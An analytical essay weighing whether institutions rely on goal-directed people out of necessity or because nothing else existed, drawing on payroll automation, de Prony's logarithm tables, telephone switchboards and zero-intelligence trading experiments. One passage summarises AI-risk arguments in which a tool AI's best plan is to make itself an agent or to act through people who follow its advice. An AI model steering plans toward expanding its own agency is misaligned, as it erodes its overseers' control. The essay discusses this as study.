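# Whether institutions rely on human decision-makers only because no other problem-solvers existed

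## Two explanations of why institutions are made of people

Firms, markets and government offices use people to solve problems that no single person could solve. Economists and sociologists have long studied how institutions organize those people, while writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask why institutions use people in the first place. One possible explanation is that hard problems require somebody who pursues goals. Another is that, for most of history, nothing else could solve them.

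The answer bears on a disputed claim about AI, that the best solutions to hard problems tend to contain optimizers. An optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions for those that best serve some goal, and adjusts as circumstances change. If the claim is true, someone who asks a very capable AI how to run a port or cure a disease should expect the solution to include parts that pursue goals, even if the AI itself pursues none. The worry is that those parts might pursue the wrong goals.

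### Institutions as evidence

The argument from institutions is that people have tried a great many ways of organising work, often under competition, and the arrangements that survived are full of optimizers. Firms have managers who hunt for cheaper suppliers, markets have traders who look for better prices, and government offices have officials who try to clear their caseloads by the end of the year and may also want a promotion. Each of these people is a component, meaning a part that an institution uses to get work done. Written rules and computer programs can be components too. If institutions could do without goal-directed components, one of them would surely have done so by now and beaten its rivals.

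Some writers support this argument by treating institutions as problem-solvers in their own right. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) describes markets and bureaucracies as inventions for processing more information than an individual mind can handle. Both reduce the world to narrow inputs (prices in a market, entries on forms in a bureaucracy) and then find patterns in them. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), calling corporations and democracies existing superintelligences.

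Still, knowing that an institution is intelligent as a whole doesn't tell us what its parts have to be like. The essay *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups markets, state bureaucracies and large AI models as technologies that reorganise information people have accumulated, and argues against treating the models primarily as agents. Someone could accept all of this without having a view on whether a market needs ambitious traders.

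The people in institutions are optimizers only in a loose sense, and some of them only some of the time. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, held that people rarely find the best action and instead rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that yield an acceptable answer with little effort, as Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. For example, a clerk who handles every awkward case the same way as the last one barely searches for a better option.

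### Two arguments about planners

Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to history. Both start from a non-agentic problem-solver, a system that returns answers, scores or plans when asked but does not act over time to bring about an outcome. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using feedback from the results.

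In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a non-agentic system, or "tool AI", for the best plan to achieve some goal. The plan must be realistic and stay within the asker's resources, such as money, energy and influence, and the best plan uses those resources most effectively. The AI is also one of the asker's resources, and may well be the most effective one. Armstrong therefore concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." This may not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or an arrangement under which people consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that it in effect acts through them.

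Readers objected in the comments that a bounded request would not lead a tool to create an unbounded agent. A mapping program asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not give directions to Timbuktu, they argued, and a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would disobey by creating an agent that never stops. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool but not what the plan contains. That seems right. Armstrong's argument is weaker in assuming that the AI is worth more as an agent than as a tool that people keep consulting, since the post offers little support for this beyond the observation that the AI is smart. Its defender in the comments claims only a toy case, and says that working out how far it applies to the real world would be a much longer project.

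*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous Veedrac, makes the case with a story. Its language model has no wants, no memory between queries and the capacity for only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. This program is a crude agent. The model did not want an agent, but Veedrac writes that it "used an agent because it was an effective tool it had on hand." Its training had made it good at producing effective answers, and a loop that tries many ideas is an effective answer.

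If planners choose agents because agents are the effective tool "on hand," then the contents of a plan depend on which tools are available. Any competent planner in 1900 would have proposed clerks to staff a tax office, but we learn little from that about what the same planner would propose if a cheap, reliable alternative without goals were available. Veedrac expects agents to remain the available tool that can achieve the most, and may be right, but this is a forecast about what tools will be available and how they will compare. The two posts do establish that a planner without goals can propose components that have goals.

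### The availability explanation

On the availability explanation, institutions contain people because people were the only general problem-solvers that existed. The reasoning has four premises.

1. Institutions face open-ended problems, that is, problems whose steps, and often whose test of success, nobody can fully write down in advance.
2. To solve such a problem an institution needs a general problem-solver somewhere inside it, because sooner or later a case turns up that no rule covers.
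3. Until recently, people were the only general problem-solvers.
4. People come whole. An institution that hires a person's problem-solving takes in the person's goals as well.

If all four are true, institutions would be full of goal-directed components even if the goals contributed nothing. The history of institutions would look the same whether or not the goals mattered, so it would not be evidence that solutions need goals. The number of institutions would not help either, because ten thousand firms that all recruited from one species are close to a single observation. No rival could have won by doing without goal-directed components, because there was nothing to replace them with.

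The nearest published statement of this reasoning is *The Resource Frame* (2026), which concerns intelligence in general. In it Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology and AI researcher, argues that every intelligence people have met came from biological evolution, directly or indirectly. Evolution kept a cognitive ability only where it supported behaviour that served survival and reproduction, so intelligence and goals always occurred together. Drexler takes this link to be a fact about evolution that doesn't constrain what engineers must build. His 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already described general intelligence as a collection of services. Scott Alexander's discussion of that report, *Book Review* (2019), illustrates the point by noting that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while people could build a car, a crane and a gun. Strategic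 planning came bundled with drives for the same reason. Both writers discuss minds and machines, and applying their point to institutions requires the further premise that firms and ministries could hire only from what evolution had produced.

Simon came close to the premise about people in a 1960 paper, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois quotes at length. Machines had by then displaced people as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive tasks. Simon wrote that people kept their greatest advantage in using the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in using their legs to cross rough ground. These are all abilities, and Simon did not list loyalty, ambition or any other motive among the things people still had to offer. The omission is only weak evidence, since Simon was comparing people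 with machines at tasks and had no special reason to discuss motives. But Simon also predicted that within much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically capable of filling every human function in an organisation. Although the date was badly wrong, the prediction shows that Simon saw no function in an organisation that only a human could fill.

Institutions have always had ways to get answers besides human judgment. An official can look up a written rule on late applications. A surveyor can read a logarithm from a printed table, and an insurer can look up a premium the same way. A court can draw lots for a jury. Rules, tables and lotteries have no goals and take no actions. If they could have done the whole job, people were never the only general problem-solvers available, and the availability explanation fails.

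Rules, tables and lotteries could not have done the whole job, for a reason that Langlois gives in discussing machines. He distinguishes parametric variation, which is variation within a known set of possibilities, from structural variation, which is any other kind. Designers who expect both square and round pegs can build an assembly line that sorts them, but that line cannot handle a whale or a bowl of petunias, to use Langlois's examples. Rules and tables have the same limit because the people who write them have to list the cases beforehand. A lottery works on any list, but somebody has to draw up the list, and the draw ignores every difference between the entries. These methods did solve some problems, so the premise is true only in the sense that people were the only general problem-solvers.

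Simon distinguished two ways of coping with an unpredictable environment, which are to build something adaptable or to make the environment simpler. The first explorers of the American West adapted to the terrain by walking and climbing. Railway companies simplified it by laying track, so that a fast but inflexible train could cross it. Standard forms simplify an institution's environment in a similar way, by making applications uniform. When institutions had a choice, they moved work to rules and machines where simplification was worthwhile, and they put people at the edges, where surprises came in. Langlois, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, calls these people buffers. A professor turns a sprawling exam essay into a letter grade that the registrar's office can process, and a physician turns a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on. The economist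 Frank Knight similarly observed in 1921 that machinery inevitably takes over purely routine operations, but that some part of the machine-tender's work almost always still requires judgement.

Grades and diagnoses are answers to questions, so a good enough non-agentic problem-solver could in principle supply them, which favours the availability explanation. But a physician also sees the patient again the next week, notices that the drug has not worked, and tries another.

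### The necessity explanation

The necessity explanation begins with the second visit. It holds that open-ended problems require goal-directed components, even when other kinds are available. Like its rival, it has four premises, and the first is the same in both.

1. Nobody can write down the steps of an open-ended problem in advance, so the solver has to find them along the way.
2. Finding them takes feedback: the solver tries something, compares the result with what it expected, and revises.
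3. Revision requires a standard of better and worse results, and the solver has to hold on to that standard while other things change.
4. A component that does all this is an agent.

If so, an institution that swaps its people for machines will need machines that are agents.

Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of premises like these. They argue that a system must identify and initiate sub-goals to solve a problem, and that under uncertainty a user often cannot specify these beforehand. Driverless taxis could not serve the public if each passenger had to dictate every action along the route, and a car about to hit something has no time to consult anyone. They also regard action as a way of learning, because every act is partly an experiment whose outcome can contradict the expectation behind it.

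One of Chai and Railton's examples is AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose play improved as its developers removed human input. It gives the premise about feedback only limited support, because chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous test of success, so it is hard without being open-ended. AlphaZero also had to act in order to learn, but once trained it can recommend a move for any position a player gives it. Chai and Railton mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as a system that people do not typically consider an agent, because it only predicts and categorises. Predicting protein structures was a hard problem, so if anything about a problem calls for agents, it is open-endedness rather than difficulty.

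The main question is whether an institution that needs feedback therefore needs an agent. An institution must learn from results, but the learning need not happen inside one component. A planner could propose, a second component could act, and a third could report what happened, with the report included in the next question to the planner. Drexler describes a similar arrangement in his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*. People supply goals as prompts to systems that only generate plans, and other systems criticise and compare those plans. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in pieces, each with a budget and a schedule, and independent monitors guide revisions. *The Resource Frame* adds that large organisations already divide their work this way, among planning teams, decision-makers, operating units and people who track progress. But people filled all of those roles, so the example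 shows that the roles can be separated and leaves open whether something without goals could fill them.

The two sides are closer than they look. Drexler grants that a single agent suits driving and board games, where decisions follow one another quickly, and he keeps agents for the bounded tasks even in a project like building a factory. He rejects a single opaque system that plans, decides, acts and audits itself. Weyl told the Harvard Gazette that digital systems cut off from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback to stay stable, and useless because they have no place in production. He thus strongly endorses feedback but not building agents, since his remedy is to keep people connected. One of Drexler's commenters raised the more practical doubt that an arrangement with so many parts might be too slow or too expensive for the work people want done.

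### What a task might need

Much of the dispute comes from running together three things that a task might need from a component.

An institution might need general problem-solving, meaning good answers to questions nobody anticipated. It might need a component that uses feedback to pursue an assigned goal, which is a goal that comes from the component's role, as a taxi's destination comes from the passenger. Or it might need a component that brings its own goals to the role. A nurse who would look after the sick under any contract has a goal of this kind, and so does a clerk who wants the supervisor's job.

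The availability explanation is that institutions needed only general problem-solving and got people's other traits because those came with it. The necessity explanation, as set out above, requires an assigned goal and feedback but not goals of the decision-maker's own, so a case in which feedback proves indispensable is not evidence that such goals are. Chai and Railton note that people still set the ends of most AI agents, which are free only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. They also see a use for more freedom, since humans revise their ends as well as their means, and an agent with wired-in responses adapts badly when circumstances change. This is persuasive about organisms, but an employer may not want an employee to revise the ends of the job.

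People's own goals can also be useful to someone other than whoever runs the institution. *Liberty by Design*, a personal essay about automation and political power, observes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians even under a direct order, and that this limits what a commander can do. Civilians badly need that limit, even though the commander did not ask for it. Saying that an institution "needs" people with goals of their own is therefore incomplete without saying who benefits.

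Agency can also be divided into four parts: goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation, and planning. A person usually has all four, but jobs often split them among several people. A management consultant plans and, after some weeks of interviews, understands the situation fairly well, but leaves the goals and the acting to the client. A builder working from an architect's drawings supplies the ability to act and enough planning to deal with a damp wall. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goals, which the deceased set.

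For each historical case, we can ask which of the four the institution wanted from the person. If it wanted planning and awareness, a non-agentic problem-solver might have served. If it also wanted someone to act, persist and change course, it wanted an agent, though perhaps one with assigned goals only. We can look for the answer in discretion, the freedom of a person in a role to choose among actions that the rules leave open. An institution that grants discretion benefits from the person's planning and awareness, but it also allows the person's own goals to influence those choices.

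Four pieces may be too few. Chai and Railton use seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their list treats learning separately, while the shorter one divides it between awareness and planning. The necessity explanation depends heavily on feedback, so each case also has to establish who learned from the results. Timaite and Castelle raise a deeper objection in *Agents without Agency*, where they contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, an inventory of what each component contributed could miss something that exists only between components, such as the understanding a consultant and a client build together. The inventory is still worth making, but a component that it lists as having no goals may belong to an arrangement that has them.

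### What each explanation predicts

A rote task is one whose steps someone can write down in advance and someone else can follow without judgement. Both explanations predict that a machine will take over such tasks and the institution will lose nothing. Payroll programs replaced payroll clerks, which is consistent with both explanations.

The two explanations predict different things once a non-agentic problem-solver becomes good enough for open-ended work. If the availability explanation is right, we should expect institutions to replace the person with the new component, ask it questions, and use its answers, without results getting worse. They should find little reason to give it a goal and let it act. Where people remain, there should be an identifiable reason other than problem-solving, such as a law that requires a human signature or a need for someone to take the blame.

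If the necessity explanation is right, the substitute should answer questions well while the work around it goes badly. Exceptions would pile up, nobody would follow through, and plans would keep running after they stopped making sense. The institution should then bring people back to act on the answers and adjust to the results, or turn the substitute into an agent by giving it a goal, the means to act and the results of its actions. This agent should also perform better than the original substitute when their answers are equally good. A stronger form of the explanation holds that tasks require a decision-maker with its own goals. It predicts that even an agent that faithfully pursues its assignment should fall short of a person who cares about the outcome, most visibly when the assignment itself is mistaken.

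Who ends up doing a job is weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Simon expected an employer to end up with fewer bookkeepers per thousand employees and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both jobs. People can therefore keep a role after a better substitute arrives because of relative costs, regardless of their goals. An institution may also adopt agents simply to save the wages of people who would otherwise act on the answers. Better evidence comes from cases where the problem-solving stays the same and something else changes, such as when a solver that first only answered questions starts acting on its own answers, or when an institution removes the goals and keeps everything else.

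## Payroll, hand calculation and the telephone switchboard

When an institution hires people to follow written rules and later gives the same rules to a machine, it comes close to removing people's goals while keeping everything else the same. Employers have done this with arithmetic, payroll and telephone calls, and the idea is older than the computer.

### Logarithms made like pins

In the 1790s the French government was replacing the old units of measurement with decimal ones, including a decimal division of the right angle that made the existing trigonometric tables useless. It wanted the new tables to be the most impressive anyone had ever conceived. The engineer Gaspard de Prony, who took on the work, recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a talk of 1824, that he soon saw he would not live long enough to finish it by the usual methods.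 Then he found a copy of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a shop, opened it at the chapter on the division of labour, which describes a pin factory, and decided to manufacture logarithms the way others manufactured pins.

Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight experienced calculators used them to work out starting values. Another seventy or eighty people did the rest by adding and subtracting. De Prony asked only that they know these two operations and write figures legibly.

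Addition is enough because of a technique called the method of differences. Take the formula x² + x + 41. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between these numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Someone who knows only the first value (41), the first gap (2) and the constant (2) can continue the table indefinitely by addition, without seeing the formula. Logarithms never produce constant gaps, however many times you take gaps of gaps, but over a short stretch, after enough rounds, the gaps change so little that a calculator can treat them as constant. De Prony's calculators therefore filled in the top line of each sheet, and the adders filled in the other ninety-nine.

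Each adder did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and the office did every calculation twice as a check. The tables contained about 2.3 million numbers. De Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of them came from formulas and the rest from the manufacturing procedure.

The adders had their own goals. De Prony remembered that many of them had come to the workshop for refuge from the political dangers of the time. In 1795 a calculator named Louis Saget asked for a raise, pointing out that he computed 200 logarithms a day and earned 2,600 francs when colleagues earned 3,400. De Prony gave him 3,000. Such goals explain why people came to work, but they did not affect what the next number in the column should be. Understanding the work did not seem to improve accuracy either. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people of "most limited intelligence",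 though he gave no counts.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage was designing a machine to calculate by differences. In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, he worked out which of de Prony's staff it could replace. It could replace all the adders. One or two mathematicians would be enough, because their predecessors had already found and published the formulas. The calculators would still supply starting values, but less often, since the machine could run for much longer between them. A few superintendents would look after the machine. Babbage estimated that the staff would fall from ninety-six to twelve, and perhaps further.

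Babbage supported this with a small working model that tabulated x² + x + 41 while a friend copied down the results. Once the numbers reached four figures, the model was at least as fast as the friend could write. The saving in staff is less certain, because de Prony seems to have exaggerated the size of the workshop. Staff lists from the time suggest that no more than 20 or 25 people worked on the tables at once. But the argument doesn't depend on the number of staff. If people who don't know what they are calculating can produce correct tables, the instructions already contain everything the task requires, and a machine that follows them will produce the same tables.

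Babbage never finished the full-sized machine, and people, the original "computers", went on calculating for a living. In 1912 astronomers were still giving large calculations to professional computers while looking for mechanical devices that would save time and money. People held these jobs for most of a century after Babbage had shown that the work needed no goals, because no machine was good enough to do it.

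### The payroll office as a program

The first business computers took over arithmetic that clerks already did. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* (1966), Klahr and Leavitt made the stronger claim that a program can replace a whole office, including its supervisors.

The argument begins with the observation that, given enough time, people build similar organisations for similar tasks. Armies resemble other armies more than they resemble universities. A large manufacturer preparing its payroll has more sums than one person can finish by the deadline, so it ends up specifying the steps, assigning each one to somebody and putting someone in charge.

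Large programs have much the same structure. They consist mostly of closed routines, which are prepackaged operations that take certain inputs and return certain outputs, and an executive program that controls them. A tax routine, for example, might receive a gross wage and return a deduction, with no information about whose wage it is. The executive program tracks the remaining work, starts and stops routines, allocates computer time, checks for errors and passes results to the next stage.

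In a payroll office, the clerks correspond to the closed routines and the supervisor to the executive program. Klahr and Leavitt therefore suggest that if programs had existed when firms first faced the payroll problem, they might well have used one from the beginning, provided it cost no more than people. According to this availability explanation, firms used clerks because people were "reasonably flexible tools" that could do both the sums and the supervising, and nothing else was available.

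A supervisor who watches for mistakes and reassigns work looks much more like an agent than someone who adds up columns does. The executive program also responds to results, but its programmer has decided in advance what counts as an error and what should happen next. The program picks a response from a list and never has to search for a new one, which was enough for payroll.

Klahr and Leavitt's best example of a working system is the Telecomputer Center at Westinghouse, an American manufacturer of electrical equipment. More than 100 sales offices sent orders to it by teletype. For each order, the computer found the goods at the warehouse nearest the customer and sent the warehouse what it needed to print labels and packing lists. It also calculated the price and sales tax, printed the invoice and updated the stock records. If stock had fallen to a set level, it used a formula to calculate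 how much to reorder. On average, the shipping instructions started less than three seconds after a complete order arrived. The system replaced several classes of clerks, along with inventory controllers and supervisors.

The Westinghouse computer shows that a system can use feedback without being an optimizer, so long as someone can list the useful responses beforehand. A believer in the necessity explanation could fairly reply that the computer was a very simple agent, since it acted on the world, took in the results (a lower stock level) and acted again, but by that standard a thermostat is an agent too. The people who wrote the formula had searched for a good way to keep warehouses stocked, and the computer did not look for a better one. If customers had stopped buying a product, it would have gone on applying the same formula.

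Klahr and Leavitt did not think this would work at the top of a firm. Senior managers often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it, and may not know when they have solved it. They rely on experience and rules of thumb. A program that replaced them would have to do the same, and no single part of it could fully control the others, much as no single member controls a committee.

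The main obstacle was single-mindedness, as Klahr and Leavitt called it. Programs did not get bored, think about one problem while working on another, or notice things they were not supposed to notice. Klahr and Leavitt quote the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who said that when a program is purposive, "it is too purposive". On this view, the programs of 1966 lacked flexible attention, the ability to drop one thing because another had become more important.

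It is hard to say which explanation this favours. Flexible attention could be part of general problem-solving, in which case a sufficiently good non-agentic system might provide it. But a manager's attention may also wander in useful directions because the manager cares about something besides the task. Klahr and Leavitt acknowledged that nobody yet knew which human characteristics were irrelevant to solving complex problems. They thought some "neurotic" behaviour might help people find the right problem to work on, but they had no experiment to support this.

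In the conference discussion printed with their paper, a participant named Caesar objected that committees talk but a single responsible person decides. Another, DeCarlo, suspected that top managers would love to have a computer-generated menu of options to blame. Both remarks concern responsibility, which could keep a person in a job whether or not they solve problems well.

The other complication came from a participant named Forrester, who argued that an unstructured task is one that people do not yet understand, and that the boundary between structured and unstructured tasks was moving quickly. Leavitt agreed that unstructured tasks become structured over time. If so, programs like the one at Westinghouse took over a job only after somebody had worked out its steps and it had become rote. More successes of this kind would not help decide between the two explanations, because both agree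 about rote work.

### Why machines stay specialised

Klahr and Leavitt expected programs to become more flexible, but Langlois gives a reason why employers might prefer inflexible ones. Langlois describes machines as "idiots-savants", excellent at one task and useless at all others, and argues that they would stay that way for economic reasons even if engineers could build more versatile ones.

Simon's example of the bookkeepers and stenographers rests on the principle of comparative advantage. Langlois notes that Babbage had already used similar reasoning about wages. An employer who divides up the making of needles need not pay a skilled temperer eight or ten shillings a day to turn a wheel when somebody else will turn it for sixpence. The employer buys only the skill that each step requires. By the same reasoning, an employer wastes money on a versatile machine if it will only ever do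 one thing very fast.

Employers also save money by simplifying the work, as the railways did by simplifying the terrain. Langlois's modern example is the computer maker Dell, whose production system let customers choose from a long menu of processors and drives. A local shopkeeper could also build a computer to order, and might ask after the customer's grandchildren. Dell's system couldn't ask about grandchildren, and Langlois argues that we shouldn't want it to, because leaving such things out helps make high-volume production cheap.

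This approach can greatly increase output. Smith's ten pin-makers produced about 48,000 pins a day, or nearly 5,000 each. By 1980 one person could supervise 24 machines making about 6 million a day, but this was a different job from making pins.

Because of these gains, employers had little reason to want a machine that resembled an employee for routine work, which explains why two centuries of mechanisation produced so few. The machines they did use had no goals, but this is poor evidence about what harder work needs, since nobody was trying to automate harder work with them. The argument also assumes that flexibility is expensive, which was a safe assumption in 2002. If a general-purpose system became cheap enough to copy into thousands of different jobs, much of the reason for building a separate specialised machine for each would disappear.

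### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

In the telephone industry, people kept doing rote work well after a suitable machine appeared, although we might expect them to leave it soon if machines are so much cheaper at it.

Early telephone operators connected two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) repeats the story that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and had been diverting Strowger's calls. If the story is true, Strowger wanted to stop the operator's own goals from affecting how calls were connected.

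A switchboard operator's work consisted largely of plugging the right wire into the right hole, yet AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. About 32 per cent of its system used dialling by 1930, and about 60 per cent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978, almost ninety years after Strowger invented the automatic exchange.

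Part of the delay was technical. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found no material saving from replacing operators, who were fast and accurate. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the larger obstacle was how much the rest of the business had come to depend on operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets from which AT&T prepared bills, and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. Automatic switching also required new handsets, new directories and a public willing to dial. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they could not enter on a numerical dial. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers.

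Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. A firm has several activities, each involving a task of its own and one task that they all share, which here is connecting calls. Automating either task reduces the unit cost of the activity by α/2. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, reduces it by a further β because the two then fit together. Starting from a cost of 1, the possibilities are:

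- 1 − β if people do everything
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The costs are then 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Replacing the operators alone makes the firm worse off, even if the switches are free. Replacing everything makes it much better off, but the firm has to pay for each conversion, and the investment may never pay off in a small market.

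Mechanical switching saved AT&T far more in big cities, because manual switching became far more complicated as the number of possible connections grew. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. Of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, 98 per cent had at least some automatic switching by 1940, compared with 7 per cent of cities outside the largest 500. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its exchange finally changed over.

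Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged AT&T, a monopoly, to make this kind of capital investment, because it could use the spending to justify higher rates. This counts against the suspicion that AT&T was slow simply because it was under little pressure to change. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to make the same change, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not show what effect strong competition would have had. Feigenbaum and Gross regard that question as difficult to settle.

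Many operators remained after a city switched to automatic exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities before and after their first automatic exchange, with other cities as a control. In places with up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which were less predictable. They were also older on average, which suggests that this work required more experience. Both explanations are consistent with this, because a caller with an unusual problem might need somebody who can think of an answer or somebody who will stay on the line until the problem is resolved.

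AT&T employed tens of thousands of operators for decades after a substitute existed, for reasons unrelated to whether connecting calls requires goals. A defender of the availability explanation can reasonably say that people remain in open-ended work today for similarly unrelated reasons. But that defence could excuse any amount of delay, so it needs to be testable. At AT&T, one could have predicted from the causes of the delay that automation would come first in the large cities, and it did. Someone who blames cost or habit for the persistence of human managers should be able to make a similar prediction.

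### What rote automation can prove

These cases rule out the extreme view that every job in an institution needs somebody with goals. They also show that the mechanism behind the availability explanation is real. For generations, institutions filled jobs with people whose goals contributed nothing to the answers, because they had no affordable alternative.

Payroll, hand calculation and the telephone switchboard provide very little evidence about open-ended work, as a simple calculation shows. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if one explanation is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last column assumes that the two explanations start out equally likely and that one of them is right.

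| Observation | Probability under availability | Probability under necessity | Likelihood ratio | Resulting belief in availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rote work passes to a machine | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Open-ended work passes to systems that answer but do not act | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Open-ended work does not pass to such systems | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

Both explanations predict that machines will take over rote work, so seeing it happen favours neither. If they predict it equally strongly, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand automated payroll offices would leave the odds unchanged. Perhaps the necessity explanation makes rote automation slightly less likely, say 0.90, because some jobs that look rote require judgement. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a single case raises the probability of the other explanation from 50 per cent to about 51.

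A single clear case of open-ended work passing to a system that only answers questions would move us much further, to 86 per cent. We set the first probability at 0.6, well short of certainty, because the rest of AT&T's business took decades to adapt to a workable substitute. The second is 0.1 rather than zero because an institution can adopt a bad arrangement and take years to notice. Someone who thinks long delays are normal might lower the 0.6 to 0.3. The ratio would then be 3, and the same observation would take us to 75 per cent.

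## Markets run with random traders

Since Adam Smith, many economists have held that markets work well because traders try to buy low and sell high. In the early 1990s Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this idea by replacing the traders with programs that chose prices at random. In some markets the programs captured almost all the available gains from trade.

### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, which are the prices they will accept. Everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest ask. A new bid has to beat the highest one so far, and a new ask has to undercut the lowest. When a bid equals or exceeds an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price was posted first. The vast majority of centralised financial markets use some form of this auction, according to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

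An experimenter creates such a market in a laboratory by privately telling each buyer how much a unit is worth to them, and each seller how much a unit costs them. A buyer who pays 7 for a unit worth 10 earns the difference of 3. The economist Vernon Smith ran markets like this in 1962. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes one with eleven buyers and eleven sellers. Theory predicts that trade will settle at the equilibrium price, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will supply. That price was $2.00 in this market, though no trader knew this. The first two units sold for $1.70 and $1.80, but prices moved steadily closer to $2.00 over five trading periods. Later experimenters got the same result with as few as three to five traders on each side.

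### Programs that bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, much of the press blamed trading by computer programs. Sunder was sceptical and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University to learn more about how such programs behave. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that the students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then wanted to compete against a program of his.

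Gode and Sunder used a trading program with a one-line strategy. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory and learned nothing. When twelve copies traded with each other, prices ended up near the equilibrium and total profit was about 99 per cent of the maximum, much the same as student traders had achieved. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

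Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared people with two kinds of random program. Ladley (2012) describes the experiment in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. The people were graduate business students, who had four minutes for each trading period. The programs, six buyers and six sellers, had thirty seconds. The unconstrained programs named random whole-number prices from 1 to 200, even ones that would lose them money. The constrained programs did the same but could not trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder repeated the comparison under five patterns of supply and demand.

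Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is the traders' total profit divided by the largest total profit possible. On average, the unconstrained programs reached 78.3 per cent, the constrained programs 98.7 per cent and the people 97.6 per cent. Barring the programs from making losses therefore added about 20 percentage points, and replacing the constrained programs with people added nothing. They concluded that human motives and intelligence had an effect of "second-order magnitude at best".

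### Why poor matchings are uncommon

A small example shows what the programs had to get right. Three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 3, 6 and 9. If the buyer who values the good at 10 trades with the seller whose cost is 3, they gain a total of 7. The price determines how they split that gain, but not its size.

| Who trades with whom | Gains | Total |
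|---|---|---|
| 10 with 3, 8 with 6 | 7 + 2 | 9 |
| 10 with 9, 8 with 6, 5 with 3 | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5 |

The largest possible total is 9, and it requires the buyer at 5 and the seller at 9 to stay out. In the poor matching both of them trade, and the market achieves only 5 out of 9, or 56 per cent, even though nobody loses money. If all six people trade, the total is 5 however they pair up, because the values add up to 23 and the costs to 18. This explains why the unconstrained programs did badly. They would trade at any price, so units went to buyers who placed little value on them and came from sellers with high costs.

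The no-loss rule allows the poor matching, but the auction makes it unlikely. The seller at 9 can trade only if an ask of at least 9 is the lowest on offer, and the other two sellers will usually undercut it. Similarly, the buyer at 5 can trade only if a bid of at most 5 is the highest.

A simplified game gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose all prices lie between 0 and 10. A random buyer meets a random seller, each names a random price that would not lose them money, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 trade in 35 per cent of their meetings. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 9 trade in only 5 per cent, and the buyer at 5 and the seller at 3 in about 6 per cent. If these meetings go on until no profitable trade is left, the market reaches the full 9 about 78 per cent of the time, falls to 5 only about 6 per cent of the time, and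 otherwise reaches 6. The average is about 8.3, or 92 per cent of the maximum. A real auction also compares rival offers, which makes it even harder for the buyer at 5 to trade before the others do.

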